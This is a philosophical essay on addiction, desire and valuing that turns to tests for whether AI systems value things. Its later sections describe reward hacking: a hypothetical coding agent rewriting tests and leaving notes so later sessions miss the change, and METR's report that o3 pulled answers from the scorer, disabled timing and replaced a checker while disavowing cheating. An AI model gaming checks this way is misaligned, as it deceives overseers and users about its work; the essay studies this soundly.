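Some of that evidence is testimony. Pickard discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan, who wrote that he sincerely wanted to stop using and told his family and doctors so, but used again and again. People usually understand why an ordinary temptation appeals to them, but on Pickard's reading, Flanagan's craving did not make sense even to him. She thinks incentive salience could produce such a craving, which in its purest form would be a "bare" desire to take the drug for the sake of taking it.

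People addicted to cocaine rated food and sex above drugs when researchers asked how pleasant or desirable each would be "in general", but they rated drugs higher when they imagined being under the influence of drugs. Pickard cites the general ranking as evidence that drug cravings are no stronger than other desires. It could also mean that people addicted to cocaine pursue it more than they think it deserves. The researchers did not ask separately about pleasure, desire and worth, so we cannot tell from the ratings which interpretation is right.

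### Distorted desire or distorted prediction

Arpaly and Schroeder's theory of desire implies that much of what drives an addict is not desire. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) explains the theory and proposes an amendment. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward, meaning that getting it sets off a certain kind of learning. In their example, a beginning dancer steps back at the right moment and his partner smiles. If his brain responds with a signal that reinforces the step, he desired the smile or something it signified, such as her approval. The theory implies that Radio Man has no desire to turn on radios, because his disposition to turn them on is not enough to make doing so a reward for him.

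The reward system compares the reward received with the reward predicted, and the difference drives learning. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the system's response to rewards received, and hold that addiction distorts the prediction instead. Suppose a dose of a drug registers as a reward of 2, but the system still predicts 8. The addict desires the drug only to degree 2 but pursues it with a force that fits the 8. On their view, people are responsible for what comes from their intrinsic desires. The extra force does not come from such a desire, so the addict is less to blame than someone who desired the drug to degree 8.

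Pober thinks the desire is the expectation. He imagines a man who loved Milky Way bars as a child and has not had one for decades. The man sees the wrapper, his mouth waters, and he buys one, but he finds it far too sweet. On the original theory, he did not desire the Milky Way, because getting it did not reward him. Defenders can say that he desired the taste he remembered and wrongly believed the bar would provide it, but it is more natural to say that he wanted the bar and was disappointed.

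Pober's main argument is about timing. A desire that leads someone to get a thing has to be active before he has it. In an experiment Pober describes, monkeys learned to press a lever for juice when a light blinked. Early on, their dopamine systems responded when the juice arrived. Later, they responded when the light blinked, which is when a desire for juice would have to begin to explain the pressing.

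Arpaly and Schroeder had considered and rejected this proposal because a prediction is true or false and a desire is neither. Pober replies that a desire and a belief can have the same content and differ in what a person should do with them. Someone might believe and desire that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston. If he wakes to gray skies, he should give up the belief, but if he has a machine that controls the weather, he should use it to satisfy the desire.

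Under either theory, the extra force counts as desire on the broad behavioral definition but not as valuing, because predicting or registering a reward is not the same as judging it worth having. If Arpaly and Schroeder are right, the addict is even further from valuing the drug than Watson supposed, since part of what moves him is not a desire in their sense.

The objection also depends on a disputed account of the brain. Pober acknowledges that he restates Berridge and Robinson's findings in terms they do not accept, since they deny that the relevant structures compute expected reward. A stored expectation also does not easily explain why rats suddenly sought salt they had only ever disliked.

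Gibson (2024), in *The Science and Moral Psychology of Addiction*, argues that addiction distorts both prediction and motivation. Gibson asks why drugs, if they only made the brain more sensitive to cues, would not strengthen an addict's response to every cue he has learned. A distorted prediction about drugs in particular would explain why addicts mostly crave drugs. But the two-signal model offers another explanation, in which the desire attaches to whatever the person was consuming when his dopamine rose, in this case the drug.

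### Desire or intention

Holton and Berridge place cravings between desires and intentions. Gibson goes further and classes the state that a drug cue triggers as a "hybrid intention". An ordinary intention settles what to do, resists reconsideration, and leads to action unless the person revises it. It also responds to judgment, so someone who intends to sell her house will normally drop the plan if she decides selling would be a mistake. A hybrid intention is just as closely connected to action, but a change of judgment does not remove the intention. Gibson compares it to a defective heart, which is still a heart although it cannot do what hearts are for.

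Cravings differ from intentions, however, because a person's intentions have to be consistent, while her desires can conflict without irrationality. A woman who has resolved to stay sober and craves a drink as she passes a bar is in a difficult position, but she is not confused in the way that someone who plans to spend the same evening in two cities is.

People also seem to weigh their cravings against other things. Pickard imagines a man with a drinking problem who is about to have his first vodka of the day. If someone he trusts tells him the glass contains only poison, he will not drink it, however strong his craving. If he is told there is a one in ten chance that it is poison, or that it is mostly vodka with enough poison to make him sick, some people in his position would drink and others would not. Changing the odds or the dose would change how many did. These are predictions rather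 than results, but they are plausible and suggest that a craving can be one consideration among several.

Whether cravings are desires or hybrid intentions, they can move a person toward things he does not value. The separation from valuing is greater if they are hybrid intentions, because then something that functions like a decision has formed without any judgment in its favor. Gibson says that such intentions become part of the addict's practical standpoint, meaning the point of view from which a person acts. But Watson used "standpoint" for the point of view from which a person judges, and a state that does not respond to judgment would not belong to that.

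### Endorsed cravings and unendorsed aversions

The mechanism behind "wanting" also drives many pursuits that people value. Dill and Holton think it produces ordinary appetites for food, drink and sex. As far as anyone knows, sugar does not act directly on the dopamine system as drugs do, yet about 90 percent of rats choose it over cocaine. Presumably the rats want sugar because they like it, and nothing is malfunctioning.

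Brain scans of people suggest the same continuity. Pickard describes work by Leonie Koban and colleagues (2023), who found a pattern of brain activity that predicts how strongly people say they crave either drugs or food. The pattern distinguishes drug users from non-users when they see drug cues, but drug users' response to drug cues looks the same in the scans as healthy people's response to food. The two groups differ in which cues produce the response. So finding this pattern in someone's brain would not show whether he valued what he craved.

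Watson's unendorsed wants also should not be defined as products of incentive salience, because some of them have other sources. The man who recoils from divorce only because of his upbringing has an aversion he does not endorse, but he need not crave anything. The squash player's urge to hit his opponent comes from anger and humiliation, and he has not learned from any cue to expect a reward for violence.

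Watson never claimed that the two systems always disagree, or that everything outside a person's values has the same origin. Incentive salience plausibly produces some of the appetites he described. It is relevant to Watson because it can produce a desire independently of the person's values, even when the desire and the values agree. A hungry man who thinks his meal is well worth eating may have two sources of motivation for eating it, and an observer could not tell them apart from his behavior.

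Dill and Holton's division between cognitive and incentive salience desires is too simple for the same reason. They also recognize habits as a cause of action, but the squash player's anger and the aversion to divorce do not fit comfortably into any of their categories.

### When judgment follows the craving

An addict who condemns his drug in the morning may think differently when it is in front of him. Watson emphasized this in a later essay on addiction, quoted by Dill and Holton, where he wrote that a person defeated by appetite is "more like a collaborationist than an unsuccessful freedom fighter." The philosopher Neil Levy develops the idea, arguing that tempted people find reasons for giving in, lack the resources to reject those reasons, and come to judge that giving in is best. In Gibson's summary of Levy's 2014 work, an addict's overall judgment is for the drug when cues are present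 and against it when they are not. If that is right, the addict may value the drug when he takes it.

Dill and Holton attribute the swings to attention. They imagine an alcoholic considering another drink at a business dinner. If she thinks only about the taste of gin and the pleasant looseness it brings, she will conclude that she should have one. She will order soda water if she thinks about her client and career, but an active craving draws her attention to the gin.

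An experiment with people in treatment for heroin addiction supports this account. Badger and colleagues asked patients taking buprenorphine, a substitute that relieves withdrawal, to choose between various sums of money and an extra dose, to be delivered five days later. Patients who had not yet had that day's dose and were craving it valued the extra one at about $60, compared with about $35 for those who had just had theirs. The present craving would be over by the time the extra dose came, so it gave them no good reason to value that dose more.

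This evidence makes it unlikely that addicts always act against their judgment at the time. But it also suggests that the craving comes first and the favorable judgment follows, as with the desires that Watson described as coloring a person's evaluations. His test is what a person values in a cool moment, so an alcoholic who praises gin only while she craves it does not value it. The experiment does not settle the matter, because the price people will pay for something may not reflect how good they think it is. Someone might pay $60 for a thing she despised if she expected to want it badly enough.

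Levy's account raises a harder question about people whose judgments change often. If an addict favors the drug every evening and condemns it every morning, the morning judgment is not obviously the real one. Watson would have to show that the evening judgment depends on the craving and that the morning judgment does not similarly depend on a passing state, such as a hangover.

### Using drugs for a reason

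Pickard argues that incentive salience produces only one of several kinds of drug craving. Some cravings are for the drug's effects. Hospital patients who have unknowingly become dependent on opioids may go home, fall ill with withdrawal, and think they have the flu. They do not crave opioids, because they do not know that opioids would help. Once someone in that state has taken an opioid and felt relief, he may crave the drug the next time, as a means to an end that almost anyone would value. Other cravings, in Pickard's view, reflect an attachment to the drug and should be explained by what the drug means to the person.

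The psychologist Lee Hogarth's work also suggests that drug use is more responsive to outcomes than many theories of addiction imply. In the experiments he reviews, people learn that two different responses earn two different rewards. The experimenters then make one reward less attractive, for example by letting people have their fill of it or giving a health warning, and let people choose between the responses without delivering any rewards. If addicts were acting from habit, they should keep choosing the response for the devalued reward more than other people do. Pickard reports that Hogarth found no such difference in most studies.

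This counts against the view that addicts take drugs out of mere habit. It does not show that they value drugs, because an action is goal-directed, in the technical sense used here, if it depends on a desire for an outcome and a belief that the action will bring it about. The kleptomaniac's theft can meet both conditions, and so can the actions of an addict who plans for hours to get a drug he thinks worthless.

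The health warnings are more awkward for Holton and Berridge, since the warnings suggest that information about harm can change what addicts choose. Holton and Berridge can reasonably answer that the craving may remain while self-control changes the choice, but this makes their claim about insulation hard to test by behavior alone. An addict who heeds a warning may have lost some of his desire, or may be resisting a desire as strong as before. To tell which, experimenters would have to measure the craving separately from the choice.

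Addiction probably mixes desires of different kinds, often in the same person. A man may drink on Friday because he wants to be with his friends, on Saturday to stop his hands from shaking, and on Monday because he walked past a bar. His desire to drink on Monday is the best candidate for desire without valuing, but it would be a mistake to describe his whole addiction that way.

### The missing human study

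None of the experiments described so far measured "wanting", liking, judged worth and second-order preference separately in the same people. A study that did so could use an everyday temptation, such as a snack that some volunteers think is not worth eating. To measure "wanting", the researchers could adapt the lever test used with rats and count how often people press a button for the absent snack, both when a picture associated with the snack is on the screen and when it is not. To measure liking, they would have people eat the snack on another occasion and rate its taste.

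Judged worth needs its own question, because someone can expect to enjoy a thing without thinking it worth having. Watson's contrast between the celibate and the man who blames the devil suggests asking people whether they would lose anything worthwhile if they never ate the snack again. The researchers should ask this while the picture is on the screen and again on a calm day. For second-order preference, they could ask whether people want their desire for the snack to be what moves them, and whether they would get rid of the desire if they could. People sometimes say what they think a researcher wants to hear, so it would help to offer them a real choice, such as whether to commit in advance to having no snacks available in the next session.

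The researchers would then need to change "wanting" without directly changing anything else. They could give each person a placebo in one session and a drug that raises dopamine in another. Different explanations predict different effects of the drug.

| Explanation | Effort while the picture is shown | Expected enjoyment | Judged worth while the picture is shown | Judged worth on a calm day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
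| Desire without valuing | Rises | No change | No change | No change |
| A mistaken belief about pleasure | Rises | Rises | May rise | May rise |
| Craving that colors judgment | Rises | May rise | Rises | No change |
| A general increase in energy | Rises, and rises equally without the picture | No change | No change | No change |

In the first case, actual enjoyment should also stay the same. The study could not easily test Arpaly and Schroeder's claim about predictions, because the reward system's predictions may differ from what people consciously expect. It would also need a comparison with something the volunteers do value, such as a donation to a charity they admire. If the drug made them work equally hard for both, it would have strengthened their motivation in general, including motivation that comes from their values.

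Measuring volunteers' second-order preferences would help to compare Frankfurt's account with Watson's. Some volunteers might fit Watson's account by desiring the snack while seeing nothing worthwhile in it, yet not care whether the desire moves them. Others might fit Frankfurt's by not wanting to be moved by their desire, perhaps because it distracts them from work, even though they think the snack well worth eating. If one group tried harder to resist than the other, that would be some evidence about which attitude does more to oppose a craving, though it would not settle which attitude represents the person's own standpoint.

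## Criteria for an artificial system

Finding out whether an artificial system values something requires separate measures, like those in the snack study. With a machine, though, the first question is whether it wants anything at all.

### Whether such a system has desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, argue that on most theories of desire some existing systems have desires. Their main example is the language agent, a program built around a large language model. Such a model is a network trained to predict the next word of a text. The program stores the agent's observations, goals and plans as English sentences and gives the relevant ones to the model, which it uses to choose the agent's next action. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident, asked what activities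 they would like, and used the answers in its plans.

On a dispositional theory, the agent wants the party because it is disposed to do what would bring the party about if its beliefs were true. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett would agree that it wants the party, because they hold that a system has a desire if attributing the desire makes good sense of its behavior. It would be hard to say what the agent's many conversations had in common without mentioning the party. Lederman and Mahowald note that this standard allows very simple creatures to have desires. Dennett makes it a little stricter by requiring that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would, which is meant to exclude thermometers.

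Representational theories require an inner state that stands for the thing desired and helps cause the behavior. The Smallville agent has one, since a sentence about the party is stored in its files and affects what it does. But this shows only that the agent has a goal. The programmers could have written "you value" instead of "you want," and the program would have passed the sentence to the model in the same way.

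Under some theories, the agent would have no desires. On the hedonic theory, to desire a thing is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it, so a system without feelings has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we can conceive of someone who is moved by duty without feeling any pleasure. Psychofunctionalists define desire by its role in the best scientific theory of human minds, and a language agent may be built too differently to qualify. Neither theory affects the broad behavioral definition of desire.

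The case is less clear for a language model without stored goals. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein think there is strong evidence that such models represent the world. In one experiment, researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the contents of each square from the model's internal activity with an error rate of 1.7 percent, and when they altered that activity, the model's moves changed to suit the altered board. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them.

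How a system learned also matters to whether it is an agent. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, contrasts reinforcement learning with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match correct answers. A program that labels photographs responds selectively to what it receives, but its labels do not affect which photograph comes next. A program that learns chess from wins and losses must make moves that lead to positions it can exploit later. Butlin concludes that reinforcement learning produces agents and supervised learning does not. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), he adds that systems that search ahead using a model of their surroundings can be said to act for reasons. A reason in this sense need not involve any judgment of worth.

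Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also consider Heathwood's narrower sense of desire, on which a person wants only what genuinely appeals to him. They suggest that a language agent might be genuinely attracted to an action if it reached it by reasoning toward its basic goals rather than through habit or some abnormal process. That may be a reasonable test of attraction, but it cannot be a test of valuing, since an addict who plans carefully to get a drug he despises might pass it.

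Many artificial systems plausibly have desires on the broad definition, but it is much harder to say what would show that one of them values something.

### What each account requires

Frankfurt's account requires a state that is about the system's own dispositions and helps to select among them. A system that had dispositions but no such state would be what Frankfurt calls a wanton. Suppose an assistant tends to agree with its users, also tends to correct their mistakes, and says when asked that it would rather not flatter people. To test whether that statement reflects a state of the required kind, researchers would have to find something in the assistant that represents its tendency to agree, change that representation, and see whether the balance between the two tendencies shifts. A separate filter that deleted flattering replies would not count, because it would select among outputs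 without representing the tendencies that produced them.

Watson's view requires a ranking of what is worth doing that can itself lead to action. The assistant might rank honesty above pleasing people but be honest only because honest answers have earned it higher scores. If so, it would start to flatter as soon as flattery scored better, even if it kept saying that honesty mattered more. It would be like the cellist who practices only because she dreads her father's disapproval.

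Bratman's account needs a policy that holds across time and contexts, so something must carry the policy from one occasion to the next. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) distinguishes states that depend on the text in front of a model from states that depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A new conversation removes the text and leaves the weights. If the assistant avoids flattery only while the text contains an instruction against it, it is following the instruction and has no lasting policy of its own. A file of notes that it writes for itself and rereads each morning is a harder case, since people also use diaries to keep to their policies. The assistant would also have to give flattery no weight when it plans, as the divorced mother does with her spite. A fixed tendency to be blunt could last but might involve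 no planning at all.

Incentive salience instead predicts a tendency that a cue triggers and that persists when the outcome loses its worth. The classic way to test for this is to devalue the outcome, as in the experiments that Hogarth reviewed. *Predictive representations* (2024) reports that the result in rats depends on training. A rat that has eaten its fill presses a lever for food less after moderate training, but keeps pressing after extensive training, which suggests a habit.

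This procedure needs two changes before it can detect anything like "wanting." First, researchers should give the artificial system evidence or arguments that the outcome is worth less, and leave the cue unchanged. Fullness lowers "wanting" for food, so a rat's continued pressing after a large meal is not good evidence of "wanting." But "wanting" can survive a change of opinion, as when an addict decides that his drug is worthless. Second, researchers have to rule out habit, which also survives a change of opinion. One way is to block the practiced route. A habit of pressing a lever does not help an animal reach the outcome once the lever is gone, whereas the rats drawn to the electrified rod climbed over a barrier to reach it.

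### A two-way test

These requirements suggest an experiment with two parts. In the first, researchers try to change the system's stated ranking by giving it reasons, then check whether its conduct changes in tasks the reasons did not mention. If the ranking changes and conduct follows, the ranking influences conduct. In the second, they change a cue or an internal state and check whether conduct shifts while the ranking stays the same. If it does, something other than the ranking also influences conduct.

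Asking a volunteer whether a snack is worth eating may affect whether she eats it. Researchers can avoid this problem with an artificial system by copying it exactly, asking one copy to rank its options and observing what another does.

The reasons given to the system should describe what is good or bad about the action and leave the conclusion open, because an order such as "Do not do this" tests only obedience. A comparison group should receive a bad argument in the same confident tone, since a system that changes its ranking equally for both is responding to the tone. Street's account suggests also checking whether a system that has come to count something as a reason also counts the necessary means to it, including means that nobody mentioned.

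Changing an internal state usually means finding a pattern of activity that accompanies some behavior and then strengthening or weakening that pattern. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods which match internal features to beliefs and desires are too fragile unless behavior anchors them. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, argues similarly that the evidence so far for patterns that seem to encode pleasure and displeasure in language models would also fit preferences, judgments of value, beliefs about the model's own states, or the tracking of a character's feelings. The two-way test therefore identifies a pattern by its effects on conduct and on the ranking, and leaves the question of whether to call it a "desire" until afterwards.

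### A coding agent that edits its tests

Designers might train an agent to repair faulty software by rewarding it whenever the program passes a set of automatic tests after a repair attempt. The agent might sometimes earn the reward by rewriting a test so that the faulty program passes. This is reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a route the designers did not intend.

Researchers ask some copies of the agent to rate, from 0 to 10, how worthwhile it is to rewrite a test that a faulty program has failed. They give other copies faults to repair, with or without a running count of passed tests on the screen. A last group works on an unrelated task, a set of accounts that do not balance, where the agent could overwrite the figure that reveals the error. All the numbers in the table are invented.

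| Condition | Stated worth of rewriting a test | Rewrites a test, count shown | Rewrites a test, count hidden | Overwrites the figure in the accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 40% | 12% | 20% |
| Reasons against rewriting tests | 0 | 37% | 3% | 5% |
| Bad argument against rewriting tests | 3 | 41% | 12% | 19% |
| Internal state strengthened | 3 | 70% | 13% | 21% |

The reasons are that the next engineer relies on a passed test as a sign that the fault is gone, and that a rewritten test once let an error in a drug dose reach patients. Neither reason concerns accounts, yet the agent overwrites the figure in 5 percent of runs instead of 20, so the new ranking seems to have influenced its conduct in a task with quite different details. It also rewrites fewer tests when the count is hidden. But when the count is on the screen, the reasons make almost no difference, and the agent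 still rewrites tests in 37 percent of runs, even though it now rates doing so at 0.

The internal state is a pattern of activity that the researchers found was strong just before the agent rewrites a test. Strengthening it raises the rate of rewriting from 40 to 70 percent when the count is on the screen and has almost no effect otherwise. The rating stays at 3. This resembles the amphetamine experiment, in which the drug made rats press more for sugar only while the cue was present. Together, the rows would be good evidence that the agent has a ranking with some influence on its conduct, and also a pull that depends on the cue and operates independently of the ranking.

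Other results would support different conclusions. If the reasons lowered the rating to 0 but changed none of the agent's conduct, the ranking would be mere speech. If they lowered the rating and also stopped the agent from rewriting tests while the count was on the screen, there would be little sign of a separate want, and the agent had probably just thought too highly of rewriting tests. If strengthening the internal state also raised the rating, the state might be coloring the agent's evaluations, as Watson says some desires do.

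The count might also influence the agent by giving it information, since an agent that sees the count may infer that its employer cares more about the number of passed tests than about the repair. To check this, the researchers could convey the same fact in an ordinary sentence instead of the familiar display. If only the display raises the rate of rewriting, the agent is responding to the cue rather than to the information. The agent may also believe that the tests are wrong, much as the person who keeps checking the oven believes that there may be a fire, so the researchers should use tests that the agent has already confirmed to be correct.

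An agent might rewrite tests because it cannot repair the fault. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), consistent failure may reflect a lack of ability and not the absence of a goal. Letting the agent report that it has failed addresses this problem, because it can do so however hard the fault is to repair.

A rating of 0 could still mean either a very low value or no value at all. To distinguish these, the researchers could ask whether anything would be lost by never rewriting a test, supposing nobody would be harmed or find out. This question follows Watson's contrast between the celibate and the man who blames the devil.

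Small additions would adapt the experiment to the other accounts. Researchers could check for a habit of rewriting tests by locking the test file. An agent with only that habit could not act on it, while an agent with a pull toward a full count might tamper with the counting program. To test for a second-order volition, they could show one copy of the agent a record of its own past rewriting, show another copy the same record described as a different agent's, and let each lock the file before starting work. If the agent locks the file much more often when the record is described as its own, a representation of its own tendencies is probably affecting which of them prevails. For Bratman's account, they could watch the agent over many separate sessions to see whether it sets aside time for real repairs and leaves notes that help it keep doing so.

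### Speech as a trained behavior

The agent's ratings are also products of training. Chatbot training uses human feedback, and people tend to approve of an assistant that condemns cheating. Training may therefore have reinforced saying "rewriting tests is wrong", just as it reinforced rewriting them. If so, the apparent conflict between desire and value would be a conflict between two rewarded behaviors. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, report that models often write dialogue that doesn't reflect their stated values, even when they reason explicitly first.

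A language model's training data also includes many accounts of people changing their minds. Schulz and Scheuber propose a way to test how much of a text's effect this explains. Before the experiment, researchers ask models from other developers to predict how the text will affect a person and how it will affect a model. If these predictions match the result, the experiment cannot distinguish a real change of state from a plausible continuation of the text. In the coding example, other models might well predict that an agent that has just read about a drug error will be more careful with accounts. They would have more trouble predicting the effect of strengthening an internal pattern, because the text stays the same.

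This control is less decisive for valuing than for anxiety, the kind of state Schulz and Scheuber have in mind. A predictable answer to an anxiety questionnaire does not make the model anxious. But a ranking that responds to good reasons, ignores bad ones and guides conduct in unrelated tasks does most of what Watson asks of a valuational system. This holds even if a well-read observer could have predicted all of it, because people's values often make them predictable too.

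The more serious worry is that the ranking may belong to a character the model is playing. As Williams says, an actor can keep track of an injured character's pain without being in pain, and a model might similarly work out what a conscientious engineer would say and do. The natural test is whether the ranking still operates when nothing calls for the character, for instance in a task with no conversation and no mention of an assistant. If it does not, the model has at most the ability to portray someone with values. If it operates everywhere, calling it only a performance begins to lose its meaning, because the model never behaves in any other way.

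The objection also applies, in part, to people. Parents praise children for saying that lying is wrong long before the children understand why, and adults tend to say what their listeners approve of. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) notes that economists and social scientists have long found a gap between the preferences people state and the choices they make. Watson's requirement that a person be inclined to act on a professed value applies to machines too. But one model can take on many characters in quick succession, so it may be unclear whose values an experiment has measured. This problem is specific to machines, because when people pretend, there is usually a person who was there before the pretense and remains after it.

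### Two habits in two places

Suppose training has given the agent a habit of saying in conversation that rewriting tests is wrong and a habit of rewriting them at work. Arguments would change only what it says, and cues at work would change only what it does. A researcher who looked only for a separation between speech and conduct could not distinguish this from wanting what one does not value.

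The column for the accounts guards against this mistake, because there is no reason to expect a habit of saying certain words in conversation to affect how the agent treats a column of figures. Reasons that could not have appeared in any training text would be better still. The researchers might invent a laboratory in which blank lines in a data file record when an instrument was switched off, and explain to the agent why the dates matter. An agent that has understood the reason should keep the blank lines when it later tidies the file, even though tidying normally means removing them.

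A defender of the two-habits explanation could reply that the agent has a more general habit of acting in line with whatever reasons it has recently read. No experiment rules this out completely. But an agent that responded to new reasons, distinguished good ones from bad, and worked out their consequences in unfamiliar tasks would be doing something very unlike the rat's lever pressing. Calling its disposition a habit would then mean only that the disposition came from training. More realistically, the ranking would carry over to only some tasks, in which case valuing may be a matter of degree.

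Looking inside an artificial system could help show whether it acts out of habit. Schulz and Scheuber describe a devaluation experiment in which one copy of an agent learns to earn an outcome through brief training and an identical copy through long training. The experimenters then devalue the outcome, either by telling the agent it is worthless or by setting its reward to zero without comment. Schulz and Scheuber think the agent's behavior alone will reveal little, since there are many ways to solve such a simple task. They give more weight to what happens when researchers silence the pathway that links the cue directly to the response. If the agent then stops working for the worthless outcome, habit was causing the behavior. This test requires researchers to distinguish that pathway from the rest of the system, which they may not be able to do in a large language model.

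The same uncertainty affects the study of people. *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-like Agents* (2026) notes that the same action may come from a goal, a habit or both, so its source is hard to infer from behavior. A manager may praise rest in every meeting but send messages at midnight out of habit. To judge whether she values rest, her colleagues would look at other parts of her life, such as whether she takes her holidays and is pleased when others take theirs. This is the transfer test applied to a person, and it also gives mixed results.

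### One source for the want and the endorsement

Another problem arises if the same rewards produced both the agent's pull toward passing every test and its approval of that pull. If developers reward the agent for passing tests and, without noticing, for giving good reasons for whatever it did, it might come to rewrite tests and sincerely defend doing so, in every context and at any length. It would then meet a criterion based on Frankfurt's account, and perhaps one based on Watson's.

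Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, argues that no amount of reflection can free a reinforcement learner from its rewards. Reinforcement learning adjusts what an agent does to get more reward, but it does not adjust what counts as reward, because learning requires that standard. One could add a higher-order reward function that selects among lower ones, but then the higher one would be fixed in advance. One could also give the agent moral reasoning, but Sripada thinks that if its basic aim is to serve its own selfish interests, a moral conclusion that conflicts with them will not motivate it. He concludes that agents of this kind are not truly responsible for what they do, and that people are not either if they turn out to be reinforcement learners.

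The argument is strongest for an agent with a single fixed reward that governs everything it does. A language model's training has several parts, including the prediction of human text and rewards for various tasks, and these may favor different behavior. After training, the model usually acts without receiving any reward, so knowing what its trainers rewarded does not settle what it is now disposed to pursue. Sripada himself allows that a learner can become attached to new things. In his example, a boy who enjoys the company of his father and friends comes to care about the Detroit Lions, a football team, and the team's fortunes then become rewarding for him.

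Two states can be distinct even if they have a common origin. Watson required that values and appetites operate independently, not that they come from different sources. A single upbringing can give a man both a quick temper and a conviction that losing his temper is wrong. The two-way test depends on how the states operate now, so it can distinguish them even if the same training produced both.

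Endorsement is weaker evidence when the same training produced both the tendency and the agent's approval of it. If training would have led the agent to approve of whatever it tended to do, we can learn almost nothing from its approval about whether the tendency is good, and little about whether the agent could give it up. The drug dealer's victim raised the same problem, and the best reply was to ask whether he could examine the implanted wish and get rid of it. Researchers can test this in a machine by giving it strong new reasons against the practice it defends. If an agent still rates rewriting tests highly after learning about the patients, but readily changes its mind on other subjects, its attitude is closer to an implanted wish than to a considered value.

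### Byrnes: desires in a model of oneself

All these criteria assume that a desire can really be more or less an agent's own. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks this assumption comes from the way people picture their own minds. In *The Active Self* (2024), he argues that people explain much of their thought and action by imagining an inner agent, the Active Self, that does the wanting and deciding. In his view, the Active Self is a learned concept, like the concept of a battery, except that nothing in the brain corresponds to it.

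Byrnes illustrates the idea in *Rooting Out Free Will Intuitions* with someone who cannot get out of bed. He finds both the thought of the soft pillow and the thought "myself getting up and catching the train" attractive. Only the thought of getting up is about the person himself, so he attributes it to the Active Self and says that he wants to get up. The pull of the pillow then seems like an outside force that stops him from doing what he wants. Yet the same brain produces both attractions in fundamentally similar ways.

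If this is right, Watson was wrong to treat values as a separate source of motivation, and identification is a feature of a person's picture of himself. But Byrnes thinks this picture still affects what the person does. Someone trying to quit smoking may find the thought of a cigarette attractive and the thought of himself smoking one unattractive. He can still carry out a quick plan, such as emptying his father's bag, taking the cigarette from the bottom and putting everything back. A longer plan would require him to manage his own mind, perhaps by visiting a friend whose smoking will weaken his resolve. To make that plan he has to think about himself and his resolution, which brings up the unattractive thought and tends to end the planning. People therefore make longer and more sophisticated plans for goals they approve of in themselves than for goals they disown.

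This view gives Frankfurt's second-order attitudes a practical role but no special authority. Byrnes supports it with everyday examples, not experiments, and some addicts do seem to plan at length to take a drug they condemn. Byrnes would say that such a person must want the drug at the time, in the sense that he finds the thought of himself taking it attractive. That resembles Levy's view that an addict's judgment shifts with his craving. But this defense would be weak if the only evidence of the shift were the planning it is supposed to explain.

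The difference in planning could serve as another criterion for an artificial system. A coding agent that changes one line of a test after its third failure has done something like taking the cigarette from the bag. An agent that also leaves instructions to keep its later sessions from noticing and undoing the change is planning around its own future conduct. On Byrnes's account, such planning suggests a goal the agent does not disown. The comparison is fair only if the agent can make equally long plans for other goals.

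Byrnes developed his account for brains, and a language model could use terms like "urge" and "true desire" simply because it learned from human writing. Researchers could test whether self-description has the effect he predicts. While the agent is planning, they could insert a sentence saying that it is about to rewrite the test, and in other runs a sentence that describes the same change without mentioning the agent. If mentioning the agent stops long plans to rewrite tests but not plans for honest repairs, the agent's picture of itself affects what it pursues. A similar sentence about a different agent would show whether any reminder of wrongdoing has the same effect.

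## What experiments on trained language models show

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes real models that behave much like the fictional coding agent that rewrites its tests. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, gave several models programming and research tasks. Most of its examples come from o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that newer models have since surpassed.

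### Cheating that the model disavows

In one task, o3 had to write a fast version of a numerical program. A scoring program would compare the output with the correct answer and time the code. o3's code searched the running scoring program for the correct answer and returned it without doing any calculation. It also switched off a step that the timing relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly. In another task, o3 replaced the program that checked its answers with one that always gave a perfect score.

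METR then asked o3 ten times whether the first of these plans adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. When asked in general terms, models also say they would never cheat in this way.

METR asked o3 whether its cheating was what the user wanted, and a person can know that without caring about it. A bicycle thief, for example, knows that the owner doesn't approve. So o3's "no" answers don't establish that it resembles the addict who condemns his drug and takes it anyway. To find out whether o3 saw any worth in cheating, METR would have had to ask about that, preferably in a copy of the model that had not just cheated. The general disavowals come closer to a judgment of worth, but chatbot training also tends to reinforce them. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating *was* what the user intended. In those cases it may have misunderstood the task,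 or seen it as a game in which finding a loophole was part of the challenge.

METR also tested whether added instructions would stop o3 from cheating on one task, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 to solve the task as intended, or not to cheat, made almost no difference, and it still cheated in most runs. These instructions are orders, so they test obedience. Another version came closer to giving o3 a reason not to cheat by saying the task would help scientists whose research had real consequences, but o3 still cheated in 14 of 20 runs. METR thinks the model could probably detect that the stakes were contrived.

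These results are consistent with a pull toward cheating that operates independently of the model's judgment. They are equally consistent with the model having no judgment, only a habit of condemning cheating in conversation and a habit of cheating on programming tasks. METR's own explanation, which favors the second possibility, is that its tasks resemble the exercises on which developers train models to get high scores more than the conversations in which models learn to comply with users. The first half of the two-way test could help decide between the two possibilities by measuring a ranking, changing it with reasons and then looking at an unrelated task, but METR did not do this.

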